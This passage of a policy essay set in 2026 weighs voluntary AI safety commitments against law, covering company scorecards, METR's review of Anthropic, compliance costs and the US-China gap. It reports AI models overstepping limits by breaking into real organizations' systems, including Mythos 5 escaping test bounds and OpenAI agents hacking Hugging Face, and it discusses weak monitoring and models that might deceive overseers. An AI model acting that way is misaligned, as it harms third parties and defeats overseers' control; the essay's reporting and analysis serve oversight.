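The evidence is better on the commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that eventually signed. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

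The average score was 53 percent. The table gives the scores of some of the larger companies.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Signed the Accord in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | No |
| Amazon | 66.7% | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | Yes |
| Apple | 13.3% | No |

The companies did well where they had a commercial reason to. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested their models for all the risks the commitment listed, and only those two had arranged to share non-public safety information with the government. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

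A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish only some of what they did. A company might guard its model weights well and sensibly not disclose how. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Some points were also generous. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

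The scores measure disclosure better than behavior, and they can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined two months later. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

The researchers recommended that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making voluntary commitments, on what they had done to keep each one. The Accord has no such provision. It does follow their recommendation to aim commitments at the companies they suit, because it covers only those that train and deploy frontier models.

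### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has given outside evaluators unusually deep access, so its experience suggests what voluntary checking can achieve. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. It covers unreleased models and describes how the company reviews a model before using it internally.

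In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed that argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

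If Anthropic's models are safe mostly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, and Anthropic is improving them quickly. Someone who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. That speaks well of the company, but it is a bad arrangement to rely on, because the public might never learn of a review that a company vetoed.

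The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access like an employee's, and linked this to its promise in the Accord. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may tell readers that it has done so and whether the conclusions depend much on what is missing. METR used this right in its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

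| | 2023 commitments | The Accord | METR's access to Anthropic since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outside checker | Not specified | The company | Anthropic |
| What standard applies | None | The company's own, until the signatories agree on one | METR's judgment |
| Are findings public? | Companies publish their own reports on major models | Not necessarily | Yes, with redactions that METR can reveal |
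| Can the checker stop a release? | No | No | No |

Some critics think even METR's access is worth little. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can take away any authority it has, and it has too many personal connections to the people it is checking. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside if it were held to the rules for accountants.

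Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, and METR's published criticism partly counters the charge that METR is too friendly. The point about authority still stands because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, although doing so after a critical report would look terrible.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A good score on an alignment test, for example, may only show that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists outside the companies could then reach their own conclusions and tell the demanding evaluators from the friendly ones.

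Her proposal conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's work, which is to avoid helping other developers speed up. If that reason is sincere, the public will see the least evidence about the most powerful research methods.

### What came out about the incidents of 2026

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gotten into other organizations' real systems. It published the three cases on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

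Outside checking therefore helped before METR read any of the material. Anthropic might not have looked so widely had it not been preparing to show its records to someone else.

The UK AI Security Institute found further problems in its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does. It published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis eleven weeks later.

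A company that investigates itself has an obvious incentive to blame the test rather than its models. Anthropic was quicker to disclose the facts than to interpret them harshly. It told Congress in a letter that some of the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and by September it had judged the models' behavior to be misaligned.

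### Disputes inside the companies

Employees can also bring bad news to the public. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It insists the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

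The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had described the problem as how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that guards valuable model weights needs rules about what its staff share, and the researchers may have broken them. But outside evaluators depend on employees who will speak frankly, and some of OpenAI's remaining staff will now say less to be safe. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell evaluators. California's whistleblower protection might not help here, because it covers disclosures of serious danger, not ordinary conversations with an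 evaluator.

In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The companies' internal models are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the companies can fix this, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

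Employees' fears are weaker evidence than test results, and employees who worry about a model are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, these employees have used the models. Their fears will also be an early test of the Accord, which covers models during training. The companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors ought to examine these models.

### What companies have done without a law

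People who trust voluntary commitments can point to much of the same evidence. No federal law required Anthropic to publish its incidents, and California's law would have required at most a confidential report to the state. Anthropic also gave up sales when it held Mythos back. Cotra notes that after the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

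Companies can also move much faster than Congress. Anthropic announced METR's access 16 days after signing the Accord. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first licensed verifiers might not start work until 18 months after the bill became law.

Companies can also reverse voluntary commitments quickly. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticized Anthropic for dropping its safety policy's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biological questions and supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange, agrees that these sacrifices were substantial.

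Both men are partly right. Anthropic has repeatedly made sacrifices for safety, but it has kept the option not to. The promise it dropped would have mattered most when a competitor was catching up, which is also when it would have been hardest to keep. A rule that applied to every developer would make such a promise easier to keep, because a developer that stopped would no longer lose customers to one that carried on.

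The evidence also comes mostly from companies that chose to provide it, so the least careful company may appear to have the fewest failures. Anthropic has published its own failures and let METR criticize it, so outsiders know more about its faults than about those of xAI, which publishes only a minimal safety plan.

### The threat behind the promises

The companies signed the Accord after seeing the government use a letter to take Anthropic's two best models offline in June. Officials can threaten to send another letter if a company breaks its commitments.

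The events of June can't explain all of the cooperation. Companies made safety promises in 2023 and agreed to testing in May 2026, and Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos before it received any letter. But without the events of June, the Super Intelligence Force's warning that it would not tolerate late notification would not have sounded credible.

The threat gives companies a reason to report problems early if they expect officials to punish only concealment, but a reason to hide problems if they expect to be punished for having them. The letter to Anthropic looked more like punishment for having a problem, because the reported cause was a weakness in its models' safeguards and not an attempt to conceal one. The tip had also reportedly come from another AI company. Companies that look for each other's faults may find some real ones, but they will be less willing to discuss their own at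 the meetings on safety standards that the Accord asks them to hold.

So far the threat does not seem to have stopped anyone from disclosing problems. Anthropic published its first three incidents a month after getting its models back, and no second letter followed. However, Anthropic had notified the victims of each incident, and they could have gone public themselves. A better test would be whether a company discloses a fault that no outsider could discover, such as an internal model that deceives the people overseeing it, but nobody can count how many such faults companies have kept to themselves.

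Officials could improve matters without a new law by promising more lenient treatment to companies that report promptly. American pilots, for example, can usually avoid a penalty if they quickly report their own accidental violations to a system run by NASA, and the reports help others avoid the same mistake. Emil Michael could write a similar promise into the reporting system he is building for the Force.

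### Nuclear power's private inspectors

The American nuclear power industry has combined self-regulation with law for more than four decades. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit every plant, grade it and discuss the grades with the company's leaders. Like the auditors under the Accord, they keep their findings private.

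But every reactor also needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut it down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute complained about poor management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticized the company's leadership again, and this time the top executives left. The private inspectors had understood the problem first, but the company took them seriously only after the regulator acted.

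AI auditors would have no such regulator behind them. The Commerce Department can take a model offline, as it showed in June, but it has not published what a company must do to avoid that. AI companies may also need a regulator more than the nuclear companies did. Most nuclear companies were local monopolies, so they lost little by telling one another about their mistakes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and each could lose both by admitting to a serious fault while the others keep quiet.

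## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Congress could have a regulator back up the AI auditors, but opponents of binding rules warn that this would help China catch up. A rule would do that only if it made American models much more expensive or delayed them long enough for China to close the gap. The state laws passed so far are too light to do either. The warning is much more convincing against a law written to slow development, which could do both.

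### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill covered the state's own costs, such as the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules.

The nearest official figure comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's revoked order. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it, or 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that trade groups thought this far too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, then asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer. Their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

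Rinehart used a similar method on a draft of New York's RAISE Act. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), the chatbots estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, and these vary widely. They are more likely to be too high than too low for the final law, because the draft was stricter: it also required outside audits and barred unreasonably risky releases. The same applies to SB 53, which has nearly the same duties as the final law.

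Take the highest guess and price it at $148 an hour, Rinehart's figure for a cybersecurity consultant:

2,810 hours × $148 = $415,880

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion. The $415,880 cost of compliance would be 0.0043 percent of that, or what the company spent every 23 minutes. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be less than half a percent of expenses. The smallest company that either state law counts as large would have revenue just above $500 million, and $415,880 would be about 0.08 percent of that revenue.

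Those hours are mostly paperwork, and the underlying safety work costs more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest rules European lawmakers were then considering for general-purpose models would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. The Future Society was arguing for tougher rules at the time, and the estimate predates the EU's code of practice. The code gives no cost figure, only a statement that assessing and reducing the gravest risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

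| Rule | Estimate | As a share of Anthropic's 2025 expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule | 333 hours a year, or about $49,000 | 0.0005 percent |
| Draft RAISE Act, first year | 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or about $158,000 to $416,000 | 0.0016 to 0.0043 percent |
| Draft EU rules for general-purpose models | 0.07 to 1.34 percent of investment in a model | At most $6.8 million to $130 million, if all its spending counts as investment in models |

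Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, when the draft Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The burden also depends on the size of the project. The same paper cites compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some kinds of system, which could ruin a small project. But training a model large enough to fall under SB 53 cost about $70 million in mid-2024, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, and €400,000 would be less than 1 percent of that.

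A law also costs companies less when they already do what it requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Some free-market writers accept this. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure rather than pre-release approval, which leaves "space for experimentation".

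### Whether rules delay releases

Even a company that can easily afford a lawyer may lose months waiting for a regulator. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which has the best evidence on this, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The paper tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation.

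Rules can delay models, but the delays GovAI found were caused mainly by data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied and regulators could not yet enforce them. Delays also became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators had explained how data protection law applied to AI. If so, unclear rules may delay companies more than demanding ones do.

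Europe's experience is an imperfect guide to what would happen in the United States. A company held up by legal review in Europe can still launch in the United States, but a delay at home would affect its largest market. Neither state law causes that kind of delay, because neither requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

Some federal measures could take longer. The review in Trump's June order can last 30 days. If every model went through it, each would reach customers about a month late, but the delays would not add up, because the company could work on the next model during the review. An emergency suspension under the FRONTIER Act, however, could also stop development.

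### Whether the state laws conflict

Industry's main worry about state laws is having to comply with inconsistent or duplicate rules, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. But a company can obey California's SB 53 without breaking New York's RAISE Act, and vice versa. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) finds that both laws require the same contents in safety plans, except that a company must explain how it "approaches" each subject in California and how it "handles" each subject in New York. A company can therefore write and publish a single plan for both states.

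The laws do differ on several other points.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the state | No express limit | The model must be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt for academic research |
| Reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after confirming it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
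| Filing with the state | None on ownership | Owners, offices and contacts, renewed every two years |
| Changing the rules | The legislature, with advice from a state department | A new state office, by regulation |

A developer can deal with the first four by following the stricter law. If it reports an incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's deadline. It then has to do some duplicate filing and has a little less time to investigate.

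The last row could cause more trouble. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the New York office may add reporting or publication requirements, so laws that match today could later differ. California can also change its law quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) treats this as an advantage of state law over federal law, which Congress may take years to update. But companies have to follow the changes in both states, and Illinois has already added outside audits.

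So far, though, the states' approaches to AI regulation have mostly converged. New York's legislators cut their maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that legislators around the country have turned to narrower AI bills after governors vetoed or derailed sweeping ones. It is therefore reasonable to fear that the states will pass fifty incompatible safety laws, but they have not done so yet.

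### What has happened since SB 53 took effect

American AI has advanced quickly since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which makes it hard to believe that the law has slowed progress much. Progress might still have been slightly faster without it. The AI Alliance, an industry group, has predicted that the RAISE Act may force company laboratories to move research out of New York, but that prediction cannot be tested until the act takes effect.

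The first big test of SB 53 suggested that it was too weak. The law did not cover the hack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because most of the incidents the law lists involve serious harm. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53.

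California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the hack anyway. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators, but no court has ruled on any of these accusations.

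Public nuisance is a much older legal idea than SB 53, and it is vague. SB 53 specifies what a company has to publish, but under public nuisance law a company can't know in advance how much testing a judge will consider enough. Preempting SB 53 would not necessarily remove this risk, because the White House's framework would preserve state laws of general applicability.

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its safety plan, but it is legally unclear what counts as breaking one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This gives companies a reason to promise little. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed these plans should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the law.

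Enforcement will probably increase. In November, StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, had created a unit to enforce state AI laws and investigate harms. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that federal action against state AI laws has centered on Colorado's discrimination law rather than frontier safety.

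### How far behind China is, and why

As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Chinese companies lead in models with downloadable weights. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among these models on one independent index on 3 December. Epoch AI calculated at the start of the year that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. Comparisons of public models may understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger models that they have not released. It is even less clear what unreleased models Chinese companies have.

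The United States leads China by about seven months, so delays matter. If it stopped developing models for a year and China did not, it would lose that lead. This is why Amodei wants an agreement with China as part of his plan to slow down, and why Marcus objects to a ban that applies only in the United States. But a company required to publish a safety plan keeps developing models while it writes the plan.

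Computing power matters far more to the gap than compliance costs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. Among Chinese developers, Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of that year and MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months. At those rates, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. Alibaba and ByteDance are larger and could afford much more. Still, if a rule cost Anthropic the full $130 million in the table above, and all of it came from the research computing budget, that budget would shrink by only about 3 percent.

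American companies can buy chips that export controls keep from their Chinese competitors, and they have the money to do it. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on staff, so immigration rules that kept out researchers could easily hurt it more than a disclosure law would. China's advantage is in energy, because it builds power plants much faster. A safety law would have little effect on access to chips, money, staff or energy unless it drove researchers or data centers abroad.

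Some safety rules could help preserve the US lead. Both state laws, for example, require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft.

China also regulates AI. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many chatbots to the public, mainly because officials want to control political content. This requirement hinders releases more directly than anything in SB 53. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites or apps, and exempts technology already public. The controls would therefore restrict Chinese companies'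 business abroad more than their research.

These two measures weaken the claim that regulation would burden only American developers. They are not evidence that China would match an American safety law, since neither requires developers to publish plans for preventing a catastrophe. Chinese companies might also be closer to the frontier without the measures.

### What it costs to have no rules

A country without safety rules can still have expensive government intervention. Because of the June letter, two of Anthropic's models were offline for up to 18 days. At its 2025 rate, the company would take in about $222 million in revenue over that time. If the two models brought in a tenth of that, the lost revenue would be $22 million, more than 50 times the highest estimate of the RAISE Act's paperwork costs. Some customers probably switched to Anthropic's other models, which would reduce the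 loss, but the company's revenue has also grown since 2025.

Foreign customers lost access too. GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does. Such a loss of access gives European companies a reason to prefer models they can download and keep, the best of which are Chinese.

It is less certain that better rules would have prevented the shutdown. SB 53 was already in force and made no difference, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model for even longer. A statute could make interventions more predictable, so that companies could plan for them and argue about them.

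Incidents also lead to harsher proposals. In July, members of Congress from both parties cited the Hugging Face hack when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In California, Bonta and a state senator have proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). A speed limit there could reduce the American lead because so many frontier developers are based in the state. Companies that want to avoid such a limit have an interest in lighter rules that prevent the next incident, although SB 53 did not prevent the Hugging Face hack.

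Polls suggest that the public would accept some delay. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup included this trade-off in its question, which made the result more useful, but it did not mention China, and support might have been lower if it had. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites 84 percent support in New York for that law. But few voters know what is in a bill, so their answers depend heavily on how a pollster describes it.

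Neither result shows that people would use AI less without safety rules. Distrust may do more damage through local politics. Kraus notes that opposition to data centers has already delayed or blocked some projects, that several states were considering temporary bans on building them, and that wider resistance could significantly slow American AI. Many opponents care more about electricity bills than about rogue models, so a safety law would not win them all over. But the National Policy Framework would let states keep their power to decide where data centers go, so they could still block the computing power on which the American lead depends. It would stop them from requiring safety plans, even though such rules cost a company like Anthropic less than an hour's spending.
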